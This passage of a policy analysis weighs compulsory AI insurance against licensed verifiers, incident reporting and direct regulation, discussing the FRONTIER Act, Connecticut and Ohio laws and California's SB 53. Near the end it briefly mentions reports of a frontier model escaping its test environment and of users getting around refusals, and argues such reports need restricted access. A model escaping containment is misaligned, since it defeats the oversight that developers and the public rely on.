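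CSIS replies that if these optimists are right, the backstop will cost nothing because it will never pay out. But a government promise to cover a $100 billion loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would be worth about $100 million a year to the industry, even if the loss never came. Developers who got the promise free would have less reason to reduce the risk. The government could charge for it, but would then have to estimate the risk itself.

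### How well the precedents fit

Weil and CSIS cite several industries as precedents. The table compares each with frontier AI on a condition that frontier AI lacks.

| Precedent | Missing condition for frontier AI | Did the older industry have it? | What the law supplied | Who did the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | A technical code | Not at first, but the same defects kept recurring | Compulsory inspection and codes | Insurers, later with the states |
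| Fire and wiring | Frequent losses to study | Yes | Building and electrical codes | Insurers, laboratories and cities |
| Cars | Frequent losses to study | Yes | Compulsory cover | Insurers, carmakers and regulators |
| Nuclear power | Losses that stay separate | Mostly | Compulsory cover, shared liability and licenses | Probably the NRC and INPO more than insurers |
| Terrorism | Bounded losses | No | Federal money | Mainly governments |

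Nuclear power is the best evidence for an insurance mandate, because the law gave insurers most of their leverage. But the NRC's role there is a reason not to rely on a mandate alone.

The example of cars supports a different policy from the one Weil proposes. Insurers founded IIHS 32 years after Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory, so crash-test ratings did not follow quickly from the law. The insurers behind IIHS also mainly cover drivers, not carmakers. The closest equivalent for AI would be a laboratory, funded by the insurers of deployers, that tested models and published the results. Insurers could set that up without a law requiring developers to buy insurance. Weil is right, though, that IIHS rates cars on avoiding pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys.

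He also points out that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses. This is good evidence that insurers will sell cover without much data, but weaker evidence that they will make the activity safer, because a satellite's owner already has a strong reason to want it to reach orbit.

### Licensed verifiers in Congress and Connecticut

Lawmakers have so far shown less interest in compulsory insurance than in licensed verifiers, which are private organizations that check AI systems under a government license. The nonprofit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation and also funded the CSIS paper, which supports the idea.

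Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer's duties would depend on its size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would report on each new model it deployed and on critical safety incidents.
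- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire a licensed verifier, which could see its unredacted records at any time.

The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Read literally, this test is weak. A model with $500 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 10 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster (an expected loss of $100 billion), even if a $1 million safeguard would remove most of the danger. An insurer would compare the safeguard's cost with the losses it would prevent, which is a better test for losses within the policy limit.

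A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Verifiers could therefore rely on the secretary's power over developers, much as INPO has relied on the NRC's power. But a verifier that made a referral might lose one of very few possible clients.

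In response to this worry, CSIS argues that nobody supervised the credit rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public license. It adds that bills in Connecticut and Ohio forbid verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check or working for them. The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly report to Congress on verifiers' independence. These rules would help, but a verifier with no shares in OpenAI would still want OpenAI to renew its contract. The government could remove more of this conflict of interest by assigning verifiers to developers and collecting the fees itself.

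The bill had not left committee by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of its supporters, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped for a committee vote that month and for new rules on containing models. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

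In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a pilot. The pilot begins on July 1, 2027, so there were no results as of December 2026. The state will set the safety goals, and the verifiers will work out technical criteria. Companies can choose whether to take part. If a verifier approves a particular use of AI, the company can cite that approval as evidence in a lawsuit. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot.

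An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, goes further. It would presume that a verified company is not liable for harms the verification covered, unless there was clear evidence of misconduct, such as misleading the verifier. This presumption could lead insurers to reward certification even when it doesn't reduce harm. Suppose a company expects to pay $10 million a year in claims, and a certificate halves plaintiffs' chance of winning. Its insurer would save $5 million a year and could offer a large discount, even though just as many people get hurt. Weil would not give developers this protection.

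### Whether regulators should come first

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from cyber insurance that governments should regulate AI safety directly and require companies to report incidents, rather than count on insurers. California has moved in that direction. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which Schwarcz and Wolff note relies on disclosure instead.

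Direct regulation can be weak too. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI takes in about every ten minutes. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model would be far more serious, closer to the NRC's power over a nuclear license.

A mandate would fix some of the problems that Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber insurance. A $2 billion policy could pay for expert inspection, unlike a cyber policy that costs $2,500. A single insurer would have no rivals offering easier inspections. But a mandate would not stop lawyers from discouraging investigators who might record what went wrong. Compulsory reporting deals with that secrecy more directly. A mandate also would not keep old lessons useful when models change.

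CSIS also supports incident reporting. Companies that voluntarily reported routine incidents to its proposed database would get some protection from enforcement. A law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, and could keep those reports out of lawsuits. Keeping them out would probably lead to more reports, but it could also hide evidence that victims need to prove causation. Congress could protect the reports but still let courts obtain the underlying logs.

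CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws, because attackers learn nothing useful from a report that a model invented a medical code. This is true of most mistakes by business software. But the database would need restricted sections for reports that would help attackers, such as those explaining how a frontier model escaped its test environment or how a user got around its refusals.

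Private oversight may also leave governments without experts of their own. In Britain, boiler inspection companies lobbied against government inspection and probably helped to defeat it. American nuclear insurers have always worked alongside a federal regulator. CSIS acknowledges that insurers don't answer to voters, but says that legislation is often too slow. Congress debated cybersecurity for decades and passed mostly narrow laws. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act made a similar case for an earlier draft. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

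Agile verifiers still need a capable agency to license them. The June draft would have given that agency $100 million a year, according to CSIS. The July bill would give the job to a new under secretary of commerce, according to its official summary, which mentions no budget. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill does little to establish the office. The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers with respect to catastrophic risk. If the federal office were too small to tell a strict verifier from a lenient one, states would have little power to make up for it.
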